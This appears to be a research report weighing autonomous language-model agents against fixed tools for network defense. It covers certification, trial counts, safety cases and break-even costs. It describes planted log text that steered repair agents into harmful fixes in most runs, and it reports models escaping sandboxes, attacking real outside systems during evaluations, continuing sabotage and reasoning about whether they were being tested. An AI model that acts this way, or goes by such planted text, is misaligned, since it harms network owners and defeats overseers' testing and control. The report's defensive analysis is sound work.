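The importance of an attack's success rate depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose planted text works 12% of the time and each attempt is independent. An intruder who has left ten log records and needs the model to misjudge all of them will almost certainly fail. But an attacker who needs an agent to take one harmful action has a 72% chance of succeeding within ten attempts (1 − 0.88^10). A 12% success rate might therefore be tolerable when a model only sorts alerts, but it is far too high for an agent that acts on its own.

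Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that repaired faults in online services. This is IT operations work rather than security, but the agents investigated alerts and could run commands, much as a defending agent would. The attacker could use only the service's public interface and tried to make the agent recommend or carry out a harmful repair, such as returning a program to a version with known flaws. The researchers tested all 36 combinations of two agent designs, two models, three services and three harmful repairs, running each five times.

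The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 runs. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. A separate language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

Ordinary prompt-injection text failed every time in a smaller test, and the agents often recognized it as an attack. The successful attacks used false information that fitted the agent's task, and they got past existing prompt-injection detectors. The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding accurate details about the system. An engineer approving the repair would see a plausible report with accurate details, so human approval may offer less protection than it seems to.

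Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to carry over to security operations centers but didn't test it. This is plausible, since agents there read similar logs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, notes that much of the other evidence on manipulation comes from general tool-using agents. The models in both experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may resist manipulation better.

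*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested an automated response system against attackers that used no planted text. The system was H-MARL Expert, the learned defender from CAGE 4. The best attacker, a language model that set goals for a learned controller, took over at least one computer in each of the 200 episodes. The best language model working alone did so in 30% of episodes.

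That shows an attacker can beat this defender, although one computer in a 500-step episode is a low bar. It doesn't show that an attacker can steer the defender. H-MARL Expert restores a computer when it finds malicious files there, so an intruder might be able to keep a server offline by repeatedly planting them there. Shaikh and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Separating the reader from the actor

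The most direct defense is to let one component read untrusted text and another act. In the strictest version, the acting component makes its whole plan from the owner's request and never sees the logs. This keeps planted instructions out of the plan, but it also prevents the agent from responding to what it finds, as it must when investigating an intrusion. Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed 41 published defenses and judged that 34 couldn't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent has read.

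A looser version lets the reader pass on one of a few fixed answers, such as "attack", "harmless" or "unsure". This blocks planted commands, but planted text can still make the reader give a wrong answer. Pandey and Bhujang's last setup, in which the model had to choose from fixed labels, comes close to testing this. The most effective planted text still got a third of the attacks classified as harmless.

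A defender can also remove the attacker's words before the agent reads the log. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that replaces text supplied by outsiders with neutral placeholders. When they repeated their attacks with the filter, none succeeded, and the agents did their ordinary work almost as well as before. This is the strongest result for any of these defenses, but the filter requires logs with a predictable structure and a complete list of the fields that outsiders can write to. It also doesn't stop attacks that arrive by other routes, such as a malicious tool.

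The filter would probably hinder a security agent more than a repair agent, which rarely needs the text a user typed. A security agent might need the 1,000 characters themselves to tell attack code from the output of a broken script, and it can't identify a phishing email without reading it.

The agent can also rely more on records that the attacker can't write freely. Manivannan and Alharthi link events using only fields that the cloud provider fills in. On the mail server, the agent could give more weight to the time of the connection and to whether the server contacted an unknown machine afterward. Once an intruder controls the server and can falsify its records, the agent needs evidence from somewhere else, such as the network equipment.

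### Limiting permissions and training for resistance

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces what an attacker can gain by manipulating it, but doesn't prevent the manipulation. The review *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cloud engineering system with narrow permissions and isolation. Every test run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure. This suggests that a restricted agent can still do useful work, but the results provide little evidence of how the system would perform under attack.

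Wang, Li and colleagues tested defenses under attack, but on general agents rather than defensive ones. They ran eight defenses with GPT-4o mini on their benchmark, AgentPI, whose tasks require the agent to base its actions on what it reads. Two defenses that check an agent's actions almost eliminated attacks that tried to switch the agent to an unauthorized tool, but they did little against attacks that changed the details of a permitted action or corrupted the reasoning behind it. An attacker could therefore still cause an agent that is allowed to isolate an infected laptop to isolate the wrong laptop.

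The stricter checks also had drawbacks. With one of the two defenses, the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks even when nobody was attacking. Another roughly tripled the running time, which could matter during a fast intrusion.

If the company only let its agent block addresses for ten minutes at a time, an attacker who misled the agent could achieve about as much as one who forged the supplier's address. Exempt lists and expiry times would work as they do for a filter. A longer list of permitted actions and targets could keep some of this protection, but some useful actions can't be undone by letting them expire, as a block can. If an intruder gets in through the wrong version of a program, reinstalling the right version doesn't remove the intruder.

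Developers can also train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, which probably explains why the crudest attacks failed in both experiments. This training helps less against a false statement that contains no instruction, because the model has to work out that the statement is untrue. It can't simply distrust everything in its logs, because it needs them to investigate.

Published tests may also overstate how well models resist attacks. Of the 37 attack papers Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed, 14 used automated search to find effective text, but researchers still test defenses mainly against handwritten attacks. A model may do well on handwritten examples and still fail against text an attacker has optimized.

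None of the 41 defenses protects availability. An attacker can trap an agent in an endless loop or make it reason at great length, which may be enough if the attacker only needs to keep the defender busy. The company therefore has to choose whether its agent fails open or closed, as it does for a filter.

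## Can an open-ended agent be certified as a fixed-function tool can?

A company buying a traffic filter can rely partly on a certificate showing that an independent laboratory tested the product against published requirements. Certification works for filters because a tester can list a filter's functions, the tested version doesn't change, and the filter behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A general-purpose agent may meet none of these conditions, and showing that its worst mistakes are rare takes thousands of trials.

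### How an intrusion prevention system gets its certificate

Many governments rely on Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. An evaluation starts by defining the target of evaluation, which is a particular version of a product with a stated configuration and boundary. The requirements usually come from a protection profile, which lists what every product of a given type must do. A laboratory tests the product against each requirement, and a national authority reviews the work and issues the certificate.

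The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US certification scheme, sets out its requirements for intrusion prevention systems in *PP-Module for IPS* (2025). The module extends a general profile for network devices and defines the product's boundary, the threats it faces, the assumptions about its surroundings and the test environment. It adds only a few main functions: analyzing traffic, matching signatures, detecting unusual activity and blocking addresses.

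A companion document describes how evaluators should check each function. On the example network, an evaluator could write a signature for usernames longer than 20 characters, set the response to "block", and send one username of 1,000 characters and another of ten. The filter passes if it drops the first connection and allows the second. The scrutiny may not be deep. The sec-certs catalog entry for the module's first version, *PP-Module for Intrusion Prevention Systems (IPS), Version 1.0* (2021), lists its assurance level as EAL1, the lowest of seven.

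The certificate applies to the version the laboratory tested. A vendor that changes the product has to submit an analysis of the changes, and major changes require a new evaluation. The requirements change slowly. Almost four years separated the first two versions of the US module, and NIAP's *PP-Module for Wireless Intrusion Detection/Prevention System* (2026) appeared more than three years after the previous version. That pace is tolerable because filters still do much the same job.

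Some of this assessment is becoming compulsory in Europe. The European Union (2024) adopted the Cyber Resilience Act to set security requirements for hardware and software, and most of the duties are due to apply from December 2027. The act puts firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems in class II of its "important" products, so their makers can't simply declare that they comply. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists the options. An outside body can examine the product's design and leave the maker to keep production consistent with it, or approve the maker's whole quality system. The maker can also obtain an EU cybersecurity certificate at the "substantial" level.

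The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the product categories in more detail. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories* explains that a product's category depends on its main purpose. Including an intrusion prevention feature doesn't by itself put a product in class II.

### What the certificates never promised

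None of these certificates measures how many attacks a filter will stop on a company's network, or how many legitimate connections it will drop. The evaluator's test shows that the filter applies a signature correctly, but the signature itself may be bad, so a fully certified filter could run a rule for which nine out of ten blocked connections are legitimate.

Common Criteria certificates also depend on assumptions about the customer. Under the US requirements, these include that administrators are trustworthy and that the filter is connected where the relevant traffic passes through it. A filter connected to the wrong part of the network protects nothing, although its certificate is still valid. Testing also cannot cover content that arrives afterward, as the CrowdStrike crash showed.

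The certificates therefore show only that the listed functions worked in one version under stated conditions. Administrators learn the rest by running the filter in simulation mode on their own traffic. Even this limited assurance is hard to give for an agent.

### Functions that nobody can list

A laboratory could list "runs commands on the mail server" among an agent's functions and confirm that the agent can do it, but an agent that will later delete the mail would also pass this test. A company deploying the agent wants to know which commands it will choose, and no finite set of tests can show that it will always choose sensible ones.

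It is also unclear what a certificate should cover. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A defending agent also has instructions, tools and credentials. These additions can change its behavior a great deal, as OpenAI found when it ran its models with its usual product software. A meaningful certificate would have to specify them all, and changing any of them would create a different system to certify.

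Europe's categories leave another gap because they depend on a product's core function. An agent sold specifically to detect and block intruders would probably need a class II assessment. A general assistant that writes code, answers email and can also block intruders probably wouldn't, even if a company gave it the same administrator account and the same instruction to secure the network.

### How many clean trials are enough?

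When testers can't list an agent's functions, they can still run it on many incidents and count the disasters, such as deleted mail. Suppose each incident has an independent chance p of ending in disaster. The chance that n trials are all clean is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting the probability of n clean trials equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. So after n clean trials, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

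The last column of the table assumes two hours per trial, the length of the attacks in Nyberg and colleagues' test on virtual machines.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the disaster rate | Time to run them one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1 in 14 | 4 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 days |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 83 days |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 days |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 14 years |

Ruling out a rate of one disaster in 2,000 incidents takes about 6,000 trials without a disaster. This standard is not strict, because a company with 2,000 incidents a year could still lose its mail once a year on average. A vendor with 100 copies of the network could finish the trials in five days, but few individual companies could afford to.

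A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the same bound to about 9,500, and even a good agent may well have one. An agent with a true rate of one disaster in 6,000 incidents, a third of the rate the standard allows, would have only a 37% chance of completing 6,000 trials without a failure.

Small tests are enough to expose common faults. The four models in OpenSec, for example, took a wrong containment action in at least 45% of episodes, so a few trials would have ruled them out. Testing for rare but very damaging mistakes requires huge samples.

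### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the trials represent the agent's future work. In June 2026, before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that its behavior was roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's tests the next month, which included internet access. Both results could be accurate, since the two sets of tests put the model in different situations. A company needs trials drawn from its own incidents. Work on learned defenders also showed that a high score can reflect quirks of the simulator.

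The trials must also be independent. If a tester runs 60 scenarios 100 times each, and each scenario always turns out the same way, the 6,000 results contain only 60 independent ones. The upper bound is then one in 20, rather than the one in 2,000 that 6,000 independent results would give. Test results could plausibly come close to this, because the choice of scenario explained most of the variation in Wang and colleagues' reconstructed accidents.

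Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a cluster of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems, all during evaluations built by the same partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

The search for those incidents also shows how easily testers can miss a failure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. It later found the fourth in records that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Most of those runs probably had no chance to attack a real system, so dividing four by 481 million would make the risk look too low.

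If testers notice only half of an agent's disasters, then seeing none in n trials gives a 95% upper bound on the disaster rate of about 6/n instead of 3/n. UK AISI similarly treats its counts of models cheating in tests as lower bounds, because its detection software may miss some cases.

Attackers cause a deeper problem than imperfect sampling. Suppose one incident in 2,000 contains wording that makes the agent shut down the mail server. Testers who sample incidents at random will rarely see it, but an attacker who finds the wording can send it every time, so the failure rate in those attacks could be close to 100%. The attacker can search for the wording on another copy of the same model, and a certificate would identify which version to use.

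The effort such attackers need is a more useful measure. AISI has measured how long its experts take to find a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that this time rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable. These tests concerned people misusing a model, but the same measure would suit a defending agent that reads an attacker's text. The company could use it to judge how much protection it has against a given attacker, without assuming that attacks arrive at random.

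### Each new version needs new evidence

An agent's behavior can change greatly when its vendor updates the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%.

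Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports the improvement. It is large, but 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. Anthropic built the scenarios to tempt the model, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. A certificate based on Mythos 5's behavior would still have been badly out of date for Mythos 5.2, and the next change could raise the rate.

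Other updates have improved some behaviors and worsened others. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to behave this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the model's safety results as mixed compared with Mythos 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5 in every test. But when tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company couldn't judge from a single safety score whether such an update is an improvement for its own purposes.

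Evaluators may test a different version of a model from the one customers get. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR was studying the model's ability to do AI research, but a security evaluation of an early snapshot would have the same weakness.

A company can keep using the same version of an open-weight model by running it on its own computers. This restores part of the certifier's assumption, although the model may still give different answers on different runs. It also leaves the company with an older model for defense while attackers adopt newer ones. Filters also become outdated, but their owners can add a signature without changing how the rest of the filter works.

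### Models that suspect a test

A fixed-function product can behave differently during a test only if somebody writes code to make it do so, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests. Regulators can treat that as fraud. A language model can infer from its surroundings that it is probably in a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

Newer models do this often. In 96% of runs in an AISI test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Considering the possibility does not mean that the model was convinced of it or acted on it.

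Anthropic's own measure comes closer to measuring behavior. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it regarded the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behavior changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a certifier would need to know both.

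Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent suspects a test in 96% of trials and always behaves well when it does. Of 6,000 clean trials, only the 240 in which it suspected nothing would be evidence of how it behaves in deployment. The 3/n calculation would then give an upper bound of one disaster in 80 incidents instead of one in 2,000. Nobody has shown that any model behaves this way, but a clean test record alone can't rule it out.

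Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right for a defending agent, which might dismiss a real server as a test copy.

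Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. This matters to a buyer because an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test may stop doing so once deployed.

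### Certifying the interface

A laboratory could certify the software between the agent and the network instead of the agent. Suppose the company lets the agent act only through a gateway that can isolate one laptop at a time, for at most an hour, and records every request. The gateway is a narrow tool, so an evaluator can list its functions, send it forbidden requests and confirm that it refuses them. The evaluation can treat the model as an untrusted user, so the gateway's certificate would remain valid when the vendor updates the model.

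A limit on harm also reduces how much testing the agent needs. If the worst outcome is one employee without a laptop for an hour, the company might tolerate one wrong isolation in 100 incidents. Demonstrating that rate takes 300 clean trials instead of 6,000. But the certificate wouldn't show that the agent isolates the right laptop. A gateway that allowed more useful actions, such as patching the mail server, would also be harder to test and would permit more damage.

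Existing government requirements fit the gateway better than the agent. The US Defense Information Systems Agency's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems Security Requirements Guide* (2025) contains 60 rules for such products and draws on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalog of security controls. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting that catalog to particular uses of AI, with separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In early 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on securing agents and began an agent standards initiative. Such controls can restrict an agent's accounts and record its actions, but they don't certify its judgment.

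### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers already use safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and railways. They suit agents better than checklists do, because whoever writes one can draw on several kinds of evidence and must state where each is weak.

The company could start from the claim that the agent won't interrupt the mail for more than an hour. One supporting claim might be that the agent's account cannot delete mailboxes, with the gateway's certificate as evidence. Another might be that staff can restore the server within an hour, which they would show by doing it. The 3/n calculation would support only the remaining claim, about how often the agent makes mistakes that the gateway permits. If the vendor updated the model, the company would have to replace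 only the evidence for that claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a similar argument about catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Two of its eight main claims are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists the argument's limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their behavior could change suddenly as they grow. New evidence can change the argument's conclusion. The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

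The strength of such a case depends on who challenges it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory tests the product itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

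A developer can also change the standard after seeing the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety tests, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's decisions about risk thresholds "a function of vibes" and asks what biology score would have crossed the next threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low, but disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A company buying an agent could avoid such disputes by writing down, before testing starts, the failure rate it will accept.

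### Testing after deployment

Testing before deployment is not conclusive, so it has to continue while the agent is in use. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. A Pentagon manual from December 2024 also goes beyond checking a product's features. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which means trials under realistic conditions with typical users.

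A company could begin by letting the agent recommend actions without carrying them out, much like a filter in simulation mode. Every incident then becomes a trial, and the agent has less reason to suspect a test because the incidents are real. At 20 incidents a day, the company would reach 6,000 trials in 300 days. The model would probably change well before then, since Anthropic released two newer versions of Mythos within about five months of Mythos 5. These trials also can't show how the agent would respond if its first action broke something, because they record only its recommendations.

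When the model does change, the company can rerun its stored incidents and have an engineer examine those where the new version's decision differs. This takes much less work than reviewing every decision again. It should catch an agent that has started isolating the supplier's server, but not one that mishandles a kind of attack the company has never recorded.

Monitoring covers some of what these tests miss. Developers often use one advanced model to review another's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. A company that relies on a monitor in its safety case will therefore need to retest the monitor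 whenever it updates the agent.

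## When does adaptability outweigh predictability?

A general-purpose agent can respond to attacks that nobody anticipated, but it can also make unexpected mistakes. Testing can't rule out rare disasters, so a company has to judge whether the benefit of stopping more attacks outweighs the damage the agent might do. That depends mostly on how much harm a single mistake can cause and on what would defend the network otherwise.

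### Unfamiliar attacks and unreachable networks

Fixed defenses work best against attacks that resemble past ones. A signature misses an attack that differs from the recorded pattern, and a playbook has no branch for an intrusion its author never considered. Learned defenders have a similar weakness. The winner of CAGE 2 classifies its attacker and switches to a policy for that type. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that this defender did very badly against a slowed-down version of an attacker that wanders through the network. It misclassified the attacker as one that heads straight for the operational server, and so chose the wrong policy.

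Attackers can also search for such weaknesses. *Trident* (2026) describes a language-model attacker that writes new attack scripts as the network's state changes. The attacker worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%. This shows that fixed defenders are vulnerable to adaptable attackers, but not that an adaptable defender would have done better.

Playbooks also have to fit the network. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) argues that playbooks need experts to configure them and often prescribe steps too vague to carry out. In its ransomware example, a good plan names the server to disconnect and the outside address to block, and has staff copy the infected disk as evidence before wiping it. An agent can write such a plan from the logs and a description of the system. That would be most useful on a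 network that has just changed, such as one a company acquired last month.

The military case for autonomy is that human security staff can't easily reach some systems or react to attacks on them fast enough. In 2016 NATO set up a research group on software agents for cyber defense. NATO's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) predicts that enemy malware will get into military networks during a conflict and proposes agents that would hunt it there, largely by themselves. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) lists the systems that need such agents, including huge interconnected networks, isolated vehicles and sensors, and infrastructure that must almost never fail.

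This is a strong argument for automation but a weaker one for open-ended agents. A vehicle out of radio contact could carry a playbook instead, and would need something more adaptable only if the playbook didn't cover the attack. A defender with an unknown rate of serious mistakes is also a poor fit for infrastructure that must almost never fail.

Recent research gives a rough idea of how fast attackers move. Rice and colleagues, writing in November 2026, state as background, not as a measurement, that intrusions spread between computers in minutes. In Nyberg and colleagues' test, the automated attacker took about two hours to reach its goals when nobody resisted. Many of the organizations in the 2025 SANS survey that take hours to respond would be too late to stop such an attack, while those that respond within minutes would probably be in time.

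### What staff gain from a predictable tool

Staff can plan around a tool when they know what it will do. If the filter always blocks an address for ten minutes after an overlong username, the company can warn the supplier and give it a number to call, and the engineer who answers will know what happened. An agent might block the address one night and patch the server the next. An engineer who finds the mail server unreachable has to work out whether an intruder, an ordinary fault or the agent caused the problem.

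A fault in a narrow tool, like the one at CrowdStrike, is also easier to trace than a fault in a neural network. Nyberg and colleagues tried to explain one of their learned defenders by training a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate it, but the tree didn't fully represent the defender's policy.

The reasons a language model gives in plain English can be wrong, so they are less of an advantage than they appear. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) read the explanations of a language-model defender that worked alongside four learned ones. The model sometimes confused which teammate had sent a message or misstated what an action meant.

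Narrow tools are also much faster. A learned policy takes milliseconds to respond, whereas in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.69 seconds for each new response from a small language model on a high-end DGX-H100 system.

Whether a delay of a few seconds matters depends on the job. On the network with a million sessions a day, checking every session at 3.69 seconds each would keep 43 copies of the model running around the clock, and every user would wait nearly four seconds. If the model checked only the 1,100 daily alarms from the detection rule, one copy could give one response to each alarm in 68 minutes, compared with 92 hours of work for people. Even at 20 responses per alarm, it would finish in under a day. The delay rules out a language model as a traffic filter, but it hardly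 matters when deciding whether to isolate a laptop during a two-hour attack, where judgment is more important than speed.

### Language models, learned policies and rules on the same task

Castro and colleagues made the most direct comparison. In CAGE 4, where the best possible score is zero, they put OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in charge of all five defenders and compared it with a team that used KEEP's learned policy.

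| Team | Average score | Standard deviation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4o mini) | −2,547 | 499 | 4,705 seconds |
| Learned policy (KEEP) | −493 | 96 | 45 seconds |

The language model took one or two seconds per decision, and the learned team was about 100 times faster, not counting training time. For both teams, the standard deviation was about 20% of the average, so the language model showed no sign of coping better with different attackers. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, it scored worse than no defense.

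The comparison put the language model at a disadvantage. KEEP had trained on the contest's scoring rule, but the researchers left that rule out of the language model's prompt to see how it would reason on a realistic network. A company would tell its agent what the company cares about. The researchers also told the model that restoring a computer disrupts users, so it avoided restores and set up decoys instead. Each setting had only two episodes, although chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

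*Incident Response Planning* tests a language model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on logs from 68,000 incidents. On two simulated incidents, one of them from CAGE 2, it recovered the network about as quickly as a learned policy and failed about as often. But the language model has a real advantage when an attack may last only two hours, because it needed no training for each new incident, while the learned policy needed 10 to 20 minutes.

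Much of this system's success came from a planning stage. Before each action, the model proposes three candidates, simulates the outcome of each and picks the one that leads to the shortest recovery. On real logs, its plans took 13.5 steps on average, with unnecessary steps counted twice, compared with 20.9 without the planning stage. Google's Gemini 2.5, a much larger model, took 16.2. About 8% of the smaller model's actions still did nothing useful, and the researchers recommend that in most cases a person check its actions before they are carried out.

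The handwritten rule in Nyberg and colleagues' test acted on every alert and did badly against the exploring attacker. Splitting each defender's total cost into the cost of the attack and the cost of the defense shows why.

| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 |
| Handwritten rule | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Best learned defender | 3,032 | 5,565 |
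| People | 1,806 | 1,069 |

The rule limited the attack almost as well as people did, but it disrupted the network more than nine times as much as they did. Its behavior was perfectly predictable, so a careful owner could have foreseen that it would be a bad defender. Predictability helps only if somebody uses it to remove the actions that do more harm than good, as administrators do when they tune a filter.

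The language models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably narrow or close the gap in scores, but apparently no one has published a test of one on the same tasks. In the collegiate competitions, Claude's agents held their own against student teams on live networks, which suggests how far agents have come. Response time is less likely to improve as much, because models often do better by reasoning for longer. In Castro and colleagues' mixed teams of one language model and four learned defenders, the best-scoring model, o3-mini, was also the slowest. Greater ability also doesn't make an agent predictable, particularly when its vendor replaces the model every few months.

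### The break-even failure rate

Suppose a company faces 200 attacks a year, and an agent would stop 20 percentage points more of them than the company's narrow tools. If each additional attack stopped saves $50,000, the agent stops 40 more attacks and saves $2 million a year. Suppose also that the agent occasionally causes an outage that costs $20 million. One such outage every ten years, or one per 2,000 attacks, would cancel the gain.

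In general, the agent breaks even when its outage rate per incident is

p = g × s / L,

where g is the extra share of attacks stopped, s is the saving from each one and L is the cost of an outage. The number of incidents drops out, because a busier company gets more of the benefit and more of the outages. The other rows in the table use invented figures to show how the answer changes.

| Network | Extra attacks stopped | Saving per attack | Cost of an outage | Break-even outage rate |
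|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example company | 20 points | $50,000 | $20 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Small office | 20 points | $50,000 | $500,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Hospital | 20 points | $200,000 | $200 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Isolated military vehicle | 60 points | $1 million | $20 million | 1 in 33 |

The small office can tolerate a fairly unreliable agent because its staff can work from their phones for a day. The hospital gains four times as much from each attack the agent stops, but an outage could delay surgery, so it needs an agent 100 times more reliable than the office needs. The hospital would also struggle to prove that its agent was reliable enough, since that would take about 15,000 trials without a failure, compared with 150 for the office.

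The vehicle gains the most from the agent because nobody else can respond, so the agent replaces very little. A military headquarters is more like the hospital because thousands of people depend on its network and it has staff on site.

The formula is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. The 20 points are a guess, and the figure would have been negative for Castro and colleagues' language model. If the agent stops no more attacks than the tools it replaces, no outage rate is low enough to justify using it. The relevant outage rate is the agent's rate minus that of the narrow tools, which also cause outages, as CrowdStrike's did. Averages are also a poor guide for a company that a $20 million loss would bankrupt.

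An agent that often makes mistakes can still be worth using if each mistake costs little. In the example, the agent's advantage is worth $10,000 per incident. If it isolated something harmless in 45% of incidents, roughly the lowest rate in the OpenSec simulator, it would break even if each mistake cost about $22,000. Leaving an employee without a laptop for an hour costs far less than that, but a day without email could cost more.

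In Nyberg and colleagues' results, the value of a learned defender also depended on the attacker. Against the exploring attacker, their best learned defender would still have beaten doing nothing if every compromise had cost 29% less. Against the attacker that went straight for the payroll server, compromises would have had to cost about 3.4 times as much for that defender to be worth using. The defender and the network were the same in both cases, so a company needs some idea of who is likely to attack it before deciding how much autonomy to allow.

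### The NSA outage and the cost of haste

In November 2026 the US National Security Agency had three days of disruption on NSANet, the internal network its staff use for classified communication. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that maintenance on PHP, a widely used programming language, caused the disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who gave the same explanation.

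The NSA closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening of the outage. On the second day it staggered their arrival, because logging in put the most strain on the network, according to Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026). Sources told Matishak that classified work continued. Officials denied that the outage was a cyberattack.

Nothing in these reports suggests that an autonomous agent applied the patches. The outage is evidence of the risks of rushing, which exist whether people or agents do the patching. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, note that organizations are racing to patch flaws that AI tools have found, and that this can itself cause glitches. If agents keep finding flaws faster, defenders will have more reason to rush.

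The agency may still have been right to patch quickly, since nobody knows what an attacker would have done with the flaws. Suppose testing a patch on a few machines for two days avoids a 1% chance of a $20 million outage. The delay is worth $200,000. If an attack through the flaw would cost $2 million, waiting costs more than it saves only when the chance of an attack is above 5% a day. The chance may be that high for a flaw attackers are already using, but that is unlikely for most others.

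When testing a patch takes two days, an agent that installs it in one minute instead of ten adds little. The agent could help more by finding every system that depends on PHP and trying the patch on copies of them, which might cut the testing to a few hours.

### Agents that advise or configure narrow tools

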